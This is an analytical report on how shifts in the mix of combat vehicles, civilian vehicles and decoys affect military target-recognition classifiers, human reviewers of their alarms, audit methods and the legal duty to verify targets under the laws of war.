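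For the months in the table, sources mostly agree to within a few percentage points. Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones* reports that the Air Force spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, put the decoy share at about 40% in October 2025. This agreement is weak evidence because the trackers rely largely on the same official reports. Anokhin does not explain how officials tell decoys from strike drones, and the nightly strike counts look rounded (300, 270, 85, 400 and 300 on five nights in December). On a night with 519 drones, an error of 50 in the strike count would change the decoy share by almost ten percentage points.

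Since the spring of 2026 the figures have become vaguer. Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026), citing the open-source analyst Clément Molin, gives 30–40% for May. Owl Insight's *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026) counts 6,421 drones in November and lists the number of decoys as unknown but very probably low. That would be a steep fall, but the newsletter gives no count of decoys to support it.

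Sources now differ even on the total number of drones launched. Rushton (2026) reports in *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* that Ihnat gave October's launches as more than 4,000 jet-powered and 4,740 propeller-driven drones. Owl Insight's figures for October imply only 5,984, but they cover night-time attacks, so daytime launches may account for part of the gap.

Its November data also show that estimating the mix from wreckage would underestimate the share of jet drones. Jets were 44% of the drones launched but 39% of those shot down, because Ukrainian defences stopped about 73% of the jets and 89% of the rest.

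### A changed proportion or a new class

Jet-powered drones became common during 2026. The main new type, the Geran-4, is roughly three times as fast as the propeller-driven Geran-2 and can fly much higher, according to Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*. The jet share of a night's launches varies even more than the decoy share did:

- 35% overnight on 7 October (46 of 130 drones), according to Vivdych (2026), in *Fewer targets, more waves*
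- 15% in the night to 1 November (64 of 433), according to NV's *Russia attacks Ukraine with 433 drones, 64 of them jet-powered* (2026)
- 68% in the night to 2 December (52 of 77), according to Vivdych (2026), in *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave*.

Whether this is label shift depends on whether and how jets appeared in the classifier's training data. If they were a separate class, a rise from 15% to 68% is a change in proportions, and the usual correction applies. If "strike drone" is a single class containing both types, its appearance changes with the share of jets, and each type needs its own row in the confusion matrix, as cars and trucks did. If the training data contained no jets, they are a new class with no row in the matrix.

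Rushton reports that another 2026 type is an enlarged version of the Gerbera decoy, which Russia fitted with a 25-kilogram warhead, according to Ukrainian military intelligence. A classifier that learned to label the Gerbera a decoy may well give the armed version the same label, because it is larger but similar in design. Correcting the classifier for a larger share of decoys would then lower the scores it gives real weapons. Ihnat had already warned in 2025 that the original Gerbera could carry explosives, so the label "decoy" never guaranteed that a drone was harmless.

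### Estimating the share of a class nobody has labelled

*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) extends label shift to field data that may contain one class absent from training. The aim is to estimate that class's share along with the shares of the known classes.

Without further assumptions, the class proportions cannot be determined when the field contains a new class of object. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a short proof in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* by moving part of every known class into the new one. Suppose the field holds 2% combat vehicles, 93% civilian vehicles and 5% decoys of an unknown type. The unlabelled images would be exactly the same if it held 1% combat vehicles, 46.5% civilian vehicles and a new class of 52.5%, made up of the decoys and objects that look just like the missing combat and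 civilian vehicles. The second mix is far-fetched, but the unlabelled images cannot rule it out.

Garg and colleagues rule out such descriptions by assuming that some images never come from the new class. In one version of this assumption, strong positivity, each known class has some images that no other class, known or new, produces. Suppose 40% of civilian vehicle images and 10% of combat vehicle images are unique to their class in this way. In the field mix above, these images make up 37.2% and 0.2% of detections. Dividing 37.2% by 40% and 0.2% by 10% gives the correct shares of 93% and 2%, so the remaining 5% must be the new class.

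Good decoys break this assumption, because their purpose is to look like combat vehicles. If one in ten of the unknown decoys produces an image that falls in the "combat vehicles only" group, that group grows from 0.2% to 0.7% of detections. The estimated share of combat vehicles then rises from 2% to 7%, and the new class disappears from the estimate. The method therefore works best for new objects that look unusual, such as a vehicle type nobody had thought to test.

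Their method, PULSE, uses the classifier's most confident scores to find groups of images that almost all belong to one known class. From these it estimates the relative proportions of the known classes and resamples the training data to match. It then treats the field data as a mixture of the resampled training data and the new class, estimates the proportion of each, and trains a second classifier to separate them.

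In tests on seven collections of images, text and biological data, the new class made up between 22% and 64% of the field data. PULSE's estimates of that share were off by 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, PULSE raised accuracy from 67% to 86%, partly because a classifier without a label for the new class misclassifies every member of it. An estimate that is off by several points is tolerable for a class that makes up half of the data but useless for decoys that make up 3%.

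Liu and colleagues let the new class overlap with the known ones, but they assume that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between any two classes, including the new one, is a linear function of chosen features. They also provide confidence intervals, which PULSE does not. In one test, they used data on mobile phones in four price classes and treated the most expensive class as the new one. Both methods estimated its 40% share well, at 41% and 39%. The three known classes each had a 20% share, but PULSE estimated them at 11%, 13% and 37%, while Liu and colleagues' method was within about a percentage point for all three.

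The model allows for decoys that resemble tanks only if its formula fits them, which nobody can check for a class without labelled examples. Liu and colleagues tested it on simulated data and the phone table, not on images. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift (2025)* shows that the conditions that make the label shift case solvable are no longer enough if the known classes also change in appearance.

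### How a misled estimate changes other scores

With a fixed threshold on uncorrected scores, the example classifier flags 2% of civilian vehicles regardless of the number of decoys. Automatic correction makes this rate depend on the number of decoys, because every score then depends on the estimated class proportions, which the opponent's decoys affect.

Suppose the 300 decoys in the example field mix are the better model, which the classifier labels as combat vehicles 88% of the time, as civilian objects 7% and as decoys 5%. An analyst who does not know this uses the old matrix to estimate the mix.

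| | Combat vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mix | 2% | 95% | 3% |
| Estimated mix | 4.9% | 95.0% | 0.1% |

The estimate counts nearly all the decoys as combat vehicles, but it looks valid because no share is negative. Suppose a civilian lorry has original scores of 0.995 combat, 0.004 civilian and 0.001 decoy. With the true mix, its corrected combat score is 0.84, below the alarm threshold of 0.923 used earlier. With the estimated mix, the score is 0.93, so the lorry raises an alarm because of decoys that may be kilometres away.

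Decoys that the classifier does recognize have the opposite effect. For the earlier object with scores of 0.60 combat, 0.02 civilian and 0.38 decoy, a rise in decoys from 3% to 20% of objects cuts the corrected combat score from 0.28 to 0.12 if combat vehicles stay at 2%. The lower score is right on average, but every real tank with the same classifier scores also receives it.

The score becomes wrong when the estimate of the mix is out of date. If the field now holds 20% combat vehicles and 2% decoys, the same object should score 0.84, but a system still using the old estimate would report 0.12 and discount a real threat. Limits on automatic updates slow a false rise in the estimated combat share, but they also slow recovery from a false fall.

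An evaluator can test for both harms by adding simulated objects of an unfamiliar type to recorded data and measuring how the scores of the civilian vehicles and real combat vehicles change. If a few hundred added objects move many civilian vehicles across the threshold, the system should not update its estimate of the mix without human approval.

### Robust methods

Some estimators tolerate a limited number of objects that belong to no known class. Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, proves such a result for maximum likelihood, the principle behind expectation maximization. If a share λ of the detections is foreign and the classifier's probabilities are otherwise correct, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−ξ)

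C × (total error)² ≤ λ + [k log(n/k) + ξ] / n

Here n is the number of detections, k is the number of classes, and the total error is the sum of the errors in all the estimated shares. The constant C is smaller when the classes are harder to tell apart. The bound holds whatever the foreign objects look like.

More detections shrink only the last term. With λ = 3% and C = 1, the bound allows a total error of about 17 percentage points even with unlimited data. The estimate in the table above is off by about 6 points in total, measured against the true shares of the known classes without the new decoys. That error is well within the bound, but it was large enough to flag the lorry. The theorem limits how wrong the estimate can be, but an estimate within that limit may still be unusable for rare combat vehicles.

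The proof also assumes that the foreign objects arrive independently of the rest. A military opponent is more like an adversary who chooses what to corrupt after seeing the data, a harder case that Lecestre leaves to future work.

*Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift (2025)* deals with a different weakness, unreliable training data. It combines several labelled sources and weights them differently when estimating the field mix, because some may not satisfy label shift. A developer with test data from several ranges could use this method to give less weight to a range whose vehicles look unlike those in the field. The method would not help if a new decoy were missing from all the ranges.

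Another approach is to train a single classifier to perform well across a broad family of mixes, without estimating the current one. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020) do this in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* and report better results than several alternatives on two photograph collections. Such a classifier has no running estimate for an opponent to distort. Like minimax rules, however, it gives up performance in the likely mix to guard against unlikely ones, and its training still assumes that each class keeps its appearance.

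In *Adversarial classification (2018)*, the analyst assigns a probability to each change the opponent might make to an object, averages over those changes, and chooses the label with the highest expected utility. The paper considers opponents who disguise objects of the class they want to hide and leave other objects unchanged. Decoys imitate that class, so the model would need to be extended to cover them.

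The averaging step is still useful for planning. An analyst who thinks the opponent is equally likely to use the old decoys, 50% of which cause alarms, or the better ones, 88% of which do, would expect 207 alarms from 300 decoys. Planners could reasonably base staffing on that average, but a check on whether operators can cope should use 264, the number expected if all 300 are the better decoys.

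## Human review and what confirmed identifications can show

When a person checks each alarm, the danger to civilians depends on how many civilian vehicles the reviewer still mistakes for combat vehicles. Reviewers' error rates are harder to predict than a classifier's because they can change with the mix of objects and with the labels reviewers see.

### The reviewer as a second classifier

In the example field mix, 10,000 objects cause 520 alarms, of which 180 are on combat vehicles, 190 on civilian vehicles and 150 on decoys. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the alarms on combat vehicles, 20% of those on civilian vehicles and 60% of those on decoys. That leaves 290 confirmed alarms, of which 38 (13%) are on civilian vehicles, and the overall detection rate for combat vehicles falls from 90% to 81%.

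The calculation treats the reviewer as a second classifier and multiplies the two error rates. The machine flags 2% of civilian vehicles and the reviewer confirms 20% of those, so 0.4% pass both. This is correct only if the 20% is the reviewer's error rate on civilian vehicles the machine has flagged. Testing the reviewer on ordinary traffic will usually understate that rate.

In the earlier example, the classifier flags 1% of cars and 11% of trucks, and cars are 90% of civilian vehicles. Suppose a reviewer rejects 85% of cars but only 35% of trucks. The reviewer would reject 80% of random civilian traffic but a smaller share of the civilian alarms, because more than half of those are trucks. About 81 of the 190 alarms would get through, rather than the 38 expected from the 80% rate. A second reviewer with the same rejection rates would reduce the 81 to about 46. If all the errors were independent,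 two reviewers would let through only about eight.

Seeing the machine's label can also make reviewers repeat its mistakes. *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) summarizes experiments in which people with an automated aid did better than unaided people when the aid was right and worse when it was wrong, even though they could overrule it. People are more likely to trust the aid too much when it is usually reliable and they are busy.

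Testers should therefore measure reviewers on the classifier's own false alarms, with the real display and workload. They can't assume that reviewers will reject these alarms, because training can encourage trust in the automation, as Hawley reports of Patriot crews. Turner (1995), in *Quantifying Human Performance of a Dynamic Military Target Detection Task*, scored 12 people on infrared video by plotting hits against the number of false alarms, a measure already used for automatic target recognizers. This allows a direct comparison of people and machines, but people may perform differently when reviewing alarms than when searching unaided.

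### How rare targets affect judgment

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists later studies that found the same effect in searches for road hazards, in baggage scans and in medical images.

Signal detection theory describes such judgments with two numbers. Sensitivity measures how well a person can tell targets from other objects, and the criterion is how much evidence the person requires before reporting a target. If z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve,

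sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The table shows how the example's alarms change if the reviewer's criterion moves by an illustrative 0.5 in either direction while sensitivity stays at 2.12.

| Reviewer's criterion | Combat vehicles confirmed, of 180 | Civilian vehicles confirmed, of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 141 | 17 |
| As tested | 162 | 38 |
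| More lenient | 173 | 70 |

If the reviewer's decision criterion depends on the proportions of combat vehicles, civilian objects and decoys, the combined confusion matrix of machine and reviewer also changes with those proportions, even when label shift holds perfectly for the images.

The best evidence that the criterion moves comes from a July 2026 meta-analysis. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a search in which 40–60% of trials contained a target and one in which 1–30% did. People required more evidence to report a target when targets were rare, and their criterion shifted by an average of 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity did not change reliably, and the analysis found no significant difference between professionals and novices.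 The 1.80 is relative to the spread among participants, so it cannot be compared directly with the 0.5 in the table.

The average probably overstates the shift for military reviewers. The shift was larger when participants were told after every trial whether they had been right, and reviewers in the field seldom get that feedback. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, which is a possible sign of publication bias. Fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, perhaps because its task was easy.

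Researchers also disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most of these misses to lapses of attention. A change in how much evidence people require before reporting a target would not explain such lapses.

For a reviewer who sees only alarms, the relevant base rate is the share of alarms that are real. In the example field mix, that share is 35%. If combat vehicles and decoys each fell to 0.1% of objects, it would drop to 4%, and the search experiments suggest that reviewers would then reject more alarms of every kind, including real ones.

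Without feedback, however, the criterion can move the other way. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted ambiguous items into categories. As one category became rarer, participants who received no feedback began to include items they would previously have left out. A reviewer who has seen no tanks for a week might start to accept doubtful trucks as tanks. The effect has not appeared reliably in visual search. Reviewing a marked object has features of both sorting and search, so testers would have to measure which way their own reviewers shift.

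### Remedies for missed targets

Inserting known targets into a search task can reduce misses. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of 250 trials. Adding 50 trials with feedback improved detection, whether they all contained a T and were scattered through the session or half contained a T and were grouped in the middle. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a second experiment, the benefit depended on how often the inserted targets matched the type being sought. The inserted trials seem to work by making targets appear more common.

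*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies for missed rare targets in an earlier study, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. That could be dangerous when reviewers check combat vehicle alarms, because a false alarm can mean accepting a civilian vehicle as a combat vehicle. Supervisors could instead insert images of both known combat vehicles and known civilian vehicles, especially the trucks that the classifier most often mistakes for combat vehicles. The answers would also show how many civilian vehicles each reviewer currently rejects. The software must exclude the inserted images when it estimates the proportions of each class in the field.

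The evidence that a second reviewer helps is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which adding one reduced the effect of rarity and another in which it did not. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

### Shooting errors when most figures are foes

Near a front line, reviewers may see mostly real targets. In the earlier mix of 60% combat vehicles, 20% civilian vehicles and 20% decoys, 84% of alarms are on combat vehicles and fewer than 1% on civilian vehicles. Experiments with simulated weapons suggest what can go wrong when most figures are foes.

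In *Friendly Fire in a Simulated Firearms Task*, Wilson, Head and Helton (2013) had 13 adults with little firearm experience aim a laser gun at a doorway. Every four seconds a person stepped into view, wearing a cap backwards if they were a foe or forwards if they were a friend. Participants fired at 33% of the friends when 89% of the figures were foes, but at only 1% when 11% were foes. Those who fired faster also shot more friends.

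In a follow-up reported in *Friendly Fire and the Proportion of Friends to Foes*, Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) had students clear rooms on one floor of a building. Errors were about as common with 11% foes as with 50%, and rose markedly only at 89%. The result comes from seven people, each of whom met only about four friends in the 89% condition. *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task* (Wilson, Head and colleagues, 2015) describes two experiments that are probably the same ones, since their designs and numbers of participants match.

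Knowing the proportions did not prevent such errors in a computer task. In *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task*, Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2016) asked students to press a key for one military robot and not for another, and told them before each block how common the first robot would be. Wrong key presses still increased as its share rose from 50% to 95%, and did so faster at the higher shares.

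*Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is unlikely* (Bedi, Russell and Helton, 2024) describes a dispute over whether people make these errors because they stop noticing what they see or because they respond too readily. If the second explanation is right, people are using a strategy that makes sense when speed matters and most figures are foes, but not when a wrong shot can kill someone.

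Expectations can have a similar effect even when the mix does not change. *Combat Identification (15au)*, a Canadian defence report (Bryant, 2009), describes a simulation in which 28 reservists patrolled a village. Briefing them to expect a threat made them slightly more likely to identify friends or neutral figures as hostile, but did not significantly improve their detection of real enemies.

A reviewer with a stored image usually has more time than these participants did and does not pull a trigger, so the effect may be weaker in review. But a reviewer who has confirmed 50 alarms in a row could develop a similar habit.

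### Reliance on identification aids

Bryant also summarizes experiments on a rifle-mounted device that sends a laser query to a soldier's helmet. A friendly soldier's equipment replies, but no reply may mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with broken equipment. The researchers compared each participant's readiness to shoot with the best readiness given the share of enemies and the experiment's rewards and penalties. The difference showed whether the participant relied on the device too much or too little.

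Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) found that participants had difficulty judging how reliable the device was. Participants trusted and relied on it more appropriately when told its true reliability. In a later experiment by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, participants relied on the device more appropriately when the display combined its identification and reliability in one element instead of showing them separately. They also distinguished friends from enemies better when that element faded as reliability fell. Bryant reports the direction of these effects but not their size.

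A single reliability figure holds only for one mix of friends and enemies. Suppose 95% of friends reply to an identification device and no enemies do. If half the people in view are friends and half are enemies, someone who doesn't reply is an enemy 95% of the time. If 99% are friends, that probability falls to 17%, although the device works as before. A user who still took a missing reply to mean a 95% chance of an enemy would rely on the device far too much.

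Asking reviewers whether they trust a system is also a poor substitute for observing how they use it. In a 2026 report, the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) found that aviators' self-reported trust was not enough to predict their use of automation. The aviators complied with the automation more when their workload was higher.

### What a display should state

A reviewer needs the base rate in a form that applies to the alarm on the screen. The display should state:

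- the assumed field mix, with the area and sensor it applies to
- when the system last updated the estimate, and from how many distinct vehicles
- the plausible range of the mix
- the expected number of civilian objects per 100 alarms, with its range
- whether the score already includes the field mix.

For the example classifier, the display could read: "Assumed mix: 2% combat vehicles (range 1–5%), 3% decoys, the rest civilian. Of 100 alarms, expect about 37 on civilian vehicles (range 23–44)." A reviewer who doesn't know that the score already includes the base rate may discount the score a second time.

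Counts are probably easier to understand than percentages, but the evidence comes mainly from outside target recognition. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) cites research in which frequencies such as "1 out of 10" communicated uncertainty better than percentages, especially to people less comfortable with numbers. The paper also reports a virtual reality test of a related idea, with usable data from 29 US soldiers.

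The soldiers judged whether an approaching figure was a friend or an enemy from its camouflage. In some trials they also saw a computer's threat estimate, shown as either a partly filled bar or a row of ten dots. There was little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate. For distant figures with unmixed camouflage, however, about 18% of "enemy" judgments were wrong without an estimate, against 33% with the dots and 39% with the bar. These percentages are imprecise, but when the soldiers had a computer estimate, they seem to have lost their usual caution about calling someone an enemy.

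The ten-dot format also cannot show small probabilities, since 4%, for example, rounds to no dots. A count per 100 or per 1,000 avoids this problem, though neither format has evidence from a comparable military test.

Even clearly stated proportions of combat vehicles, civilian objects and decoys may influence reviewers less than what they have just seen. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) notes that expectations from experience affect visual search differently from expectations based on instructions. Reviewers may therefore need practice on a realistic mix of objects as well as a better display of the proportions.

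### Random audits of alarms

Confirmed identifications can test whether the correction works. They need better evidence than the image the classifier used, such as a closer view from another sensor or an inspection on the ground. If the field mix and confusion matrix are right, a random sample of 100 alarms should contain about 37 civilian vehicles, and 95% of such samples should contain between 27 and 46. A count of 60 would mean that the mix, the matrix or both are wrong.

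An auditor can test corrected scores in the same way. Of 100 randomly chosen objects with scores close to 0.90 for combat vehicle, 90 should be combat vehicles, give or take six.

Some alarms may be on civilian objects even if human review finds none. If a share p of alarms is civilian, the probability that 100 randomly chosen alarms include none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This probability is 5% when p = 2.95%, so if 100 checks find no civilian objects, the upper limit on the civilian share is about 3% at 95% confidence. For n such checks, the limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.5% takes about 600 checks. If the 100 checked alarms come from a single day's 520, the other 420 could still include 13 on civilian vehicles.

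The 3% limit also assumes that the auditors recognize every civilian vehicle. If trucks are the only civilian vehicles among the alarms and the auditors recognize only 35% of them, as the reviewers did above, the same clean result allows a civilian share of up to about 8%.

The sample of alarms to audit must be random and fixed before anyone knows what the objects are. Objects that the auditors cannot identify need to stay in the count. If 80 of 100 sampled alarms are combat vehicles or decoys and the other 20 remain unidentified, the civilian share of the sample could be from 0% to 20%.

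### Sampling below the alarm threshold

An audit of alarms cannot show how many combat vehicles the classifier missed. In the example, 9,480 objects raise no alarm, and only 20 of them are combat vehicles. A random sample of 690 of these objects would contain, on average, between one and two combat vehicles.

Sampling more heavily just below the threshold is more efficient. Suppose 480 objects have scores in that range and include 15 of the missed combat vehicles, while the other 9,000 include five. An auditor who checks half of the first group and one in twenty of the second also identifies 690 objects, but can expect to find about eight combat vehicles. Each one from the first group counts as two and each from the second as 20, so that on average the estimate comes to

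7.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 20 = 20

The estimate is right on average but can vary widely, because a single combat vehicle in the low-scoring group adds 20 to it. Skipping that group would avoid the variation but leave out any type of combat vehicle that the classifier mislabels with high confidence.

### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Identifying objects is slow, whereas the classifier scores every one of them. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. It takes the average prediction for all objects and adds the average error found in a small, randomly chosen labelled sample:

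estimate = average prediction for all objects + average of (true label − prediction) in the sample

Suppose the corrected scores imply that 36.5% of 5,200 alarms are on civilian vehicles. Auditors identify the objects behind 200 randomly chosen alarms and find that 42% are civilian vehicles, while the scores for those same 200 implied 36%. The scores are therefore six percentage points too low on average, and adding this difference to 36.5% gives an estimate of 42.5% for all 5,200 alarms.

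Using only the 200 labels would give a 95% margin of error of about 6.8 points. If the scores account for half of the variation in the true labels, the combined method reduces the margin to about 4.9 points, which would otherwise require auditors to identify about 385 alarms.

This method does not assume label shift. Poor predictions make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, as long as the labelled objects are a random sample of the objects the estimate covers. If the predictions are nearly useless, the combined estimate can be less precise than one based on the labels alone, so a common variant gives the predictions less weight. The usual margins of error fail when the sample contains very few civilian vehicles. If it contains none, the 3/n limit is safer.

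### Selective labels

Most military records are not random samples. An object's identity is usually confirmed only if someone inspected or attacked it, and those objects were chosen partly because of their scores. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

In the example, reviewers confirm 290 of the 520 alarms. If only those 290 receive a later identification, 38 of the identified alarms (13%) are civilian, compared with 36.5% of all alarms. An analyst who divides those 38 known mistakes by the 9,500 civilian vehicles would estimate the classifier's false positive rate at 0.4% instead of 2%.

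Using 0.4% in the matrix method would distort later corrections too. With no decoys, a true combat share of 2% and a detection rate of 90%, the alarm rate is 3.76%. The analyst would estimate a combat share of

(3.76% − 0.4%) / (90% − 0.4%) = 3.75%

That is almost twice the true share, and it would raise the corrected combat scores of civilian vehicles across the whole area.

Errors in the record of attacks are harder to find. Suppose ten of 100 attacked vehicles were civilian, but the military accepts reports of harm for only three. If its database stores the other seven as correct identifications, the recorded error rate is 3% instead of 10%. Denials like the US military's after its 2019 strike near Barisha, Syria, can produce such false records. A classifier retrained on them would learn to label similar civilian vehicles as combat vehicles, and a test on the same records would count those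 labels as correct.

A database should record an object as "unknown" unless there is positive evidence of what it was. It should keep the classifier's label, the reviewer's decision and the later evidence in separate fields, and record why someone selected the object for identification. Weighting can correct for uneven selection only if every object had a known chance of being chosen. Sending a small random share of rejected alarms and unflagged objects for full identification would give these objects a known chance, without anyone having to attack an object to learn what it was.

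## Civilian harm and the legal duty to verify

The laws of war allow attacks only on military objectives, and the mix of objects largely determines how often a classifier's alarm is for something else. The treaties require attackers to distinguish military objectives from civilian objects, to treat doubtful cases as civilian and to verify targets as far as they can, but they don't set numerical error rates. Reviewers have to translate those duties into numbers before they can test a classifier against them.

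### Distinction, doubt and verification

Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilian objects from military objectives and to direct their operations only against the latter. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage at the time.

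Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Under Article 52(3), if an attacker doubts whether an object that normally has a civilian purpose, such as a house or school, is in military use, the attacker must presume that it is not. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, consider it self-evident that doubt can also rule out attacks on other kinds of object. In one of their examples, an attacker must decide whether an infrared image shows a military or a civilian vehicle, which is also the example classifier's task.

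The United States is not a party to the protocol but accepts much of it as customary law. The presumption of civilian status was long an exception, and earlier editions of the Defense Department's Law of War Manual stated that customary law did not include it. The July 2023 revision requires commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

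Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its objectives are military. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that this duty covers every stage at which a mistake could put civilians at risk, including the choice of classification method and its features. Wolf considers a precaution feasible when its humanitarian benefits outweigh its military disadvantages, such as delay or missed targets.

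Article 36 covers weapons rather than individual attacks. It requires a state that develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

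No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons. In the week of 18 November 2026, states at a UN conference on conventional weapons were deciding whether to start negotiating one, according to *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of an article in The Intercept. The UN definition covers only systems that both select and strike a target, so a classifier that proposes targets to people would fall outside it.

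### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

Wolf's article is about decision support systems, which propose targets for a human operator to accept or reject. Wolf recommends establishing the system's false positive rate as one of the first precautions. A commander can then judge whether the system distinguishes well enough to be lawful and whether further precautions are worth taking. Wolf writes that using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack if the rate is extremely high and the operators do not correct it.

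The article uses the rate of false positives in two senses. Wolf first defines it as the share of non-targets that the system wrongly classifies as targets. In a later example, a person who shows all the features that the system looks for has a 99% probability of being a target, and Wolf gives the rate of false positives as 1 in 100. Here the rate is the wrong-alarm share, the share of proposed targets that are not targets. Another example, in which two out of ten classified potential targets are false positives, probably also uses this second sense.

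The table shows both quantities for the example classifier.

| | Training mix | Field mix |
|---|---|---|
| Share of civilian vehicles that cause an alarm | 2% | 2% |
| Share of all non-targets, including decoys, that cause an alarm | 26% | 3.5% |
| Share of alarms that fall on civilian vehicles | 1.4% | 36.5% |
| Share of alarms that fall on any non-target | 37% | 65% |

For civilian vehicles, the two meanings give similar numbers in the training mix (2% and 1.4%), so a reader of a balanced test might not notice the difference. In the field mix, the numbers are 2% and 36.5%. If a legal test allowed "at most 5% false positives" on civilian vehicles, whether the system passed in the field would depend on which meaning was used.

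The ambiguity also affects whether a precaution counts as feasible. Suppose a reviewer reads that the false positive rate for civilian vehicles is 2% and takes this to mean that 2% of alarms are on civilian vehicles. With 520 alarms per 10,000 objects, the reviewer would expect about ten such alarms and conclude that halving the rate would prevent about five. It would actually prevent 95, so the reviewer might dismiss an extra hour of checking as excessive when the correct figure would make it seem clearly worthwhile.

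Wolf's 99% also depends on the proportion of targets in the population. If targets fall from 2% of the population to 0.2%, while the features of targets and non-targets stay the same, the probability drops to about 91%. About 1 in 11 proposed targets would then be wrong instead of 1 in 100. Wolf does discuss a system that moves to a different population. In the training data, most targets belong to one ethnic group and most civilians to another, but where the system operates, the civilians belong to the same group as the targets. Correcting the proportions would not solve this problem, because the features of the civilian class have changed.

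A legal review needs both the probability that a proposed target is civilian and the false positive rate. Someone deciding on an attack needs the first, which depends on the proportions of combat vehicles, civilian objects and decoys. The second is the risk that a civilian vehicle passing the sensor triggers an alarm. A clear test would set limits such as "at most 5 of every 100 proposed targets are civilian" or "at most 5 of every 10,000 civilian vehicles trigger an alarm". Neither measure is the share of attacks that hit civilians, because reviewers reject some alarms.

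### The reported 10% error of Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Israel had used a system called Lavender to identify members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza. According to the report, Lavender gave most of Gaza's 2.33 million residents a rating from 1 to 100 and proposed those above a threshold as targets. At its peak, the list of proposed targets held as many as 37,000 people. The magazine's sources put the error rate at about 10%.

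They said that intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred people whom the system had selected, so the 10% is a share of proposed targets. It also cannot be the false positive rate, because 10% of the residents who belonged to neither group would be about 230,000 people, six times as many as the list ever held. If 10% of 37,000 entries were wrong, 3,700 people would have been listed in error, and the false positive rate over all non-members would be about 0.16%.

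The 10% is more relevant to each attack than the 0.16%, which on its own might lead a reviewer to consider the system extremely accurate. Both figures hold only for one threshold and one population. According to the report, the number of people on the list changed with how broadly the army defined an operative. Lowering the threshold adds people with weaker evidence against them, so the error rate among the added names would normally be higher than 10%.

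The list's error rate would also rise if members became rarer. Suppose half of the 33,300 correctly listed people had died or left Gaza, and the army ran the system again with the same threshold. The new list would contain 16,650 members and still about 3,700 others, so 18% of it would be wrong. Operators reportedly checked that the person was male, which would not have removed any of the wrongly listed men.

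Israel disputes the account. Its military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Wolf notes that Israel has also argued that critics should consider the whole targeting process, in which it says it verifies targets as it would without such systems. If so, the 10% would be the error in what analysts received, not in what the military attacked. Wolf uses the report as an illustration without assuming it is accurate.

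### How certain an attacker must be

The protocol does not specify how much doubt triggers the presumption of civilian status. If any doubt were enough, an attacker could almost never rely on a sensor. Schmitt and Schauss reject that reading as contrary to long-standing state practice.

They also reject a single threshold of certainty for all attacks. In their view, the required certainty depends on the situation, including the military value of the target and the risks of acting or waiting. They express their approach in formulas but warn against applying them mechanically, and leave it to the reasonable commander to decide when the evidence is sufficient.

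With a fixed threshold of 90%, an attacker needs the same probability for a parked supply truck as for a missile launcher about to fire. A variable threshold can instead follow the rule for minimizing expected cost, p > c / (1 + c), where c is how many times worse a mistaken attack is than leaving a real target alone. If a mistaken attack is 12 times as bad as leaving the truck alone, but only three times as bad as letting the launcher fire, the required probabilities are 92% for the truck and 75% for the launcher.

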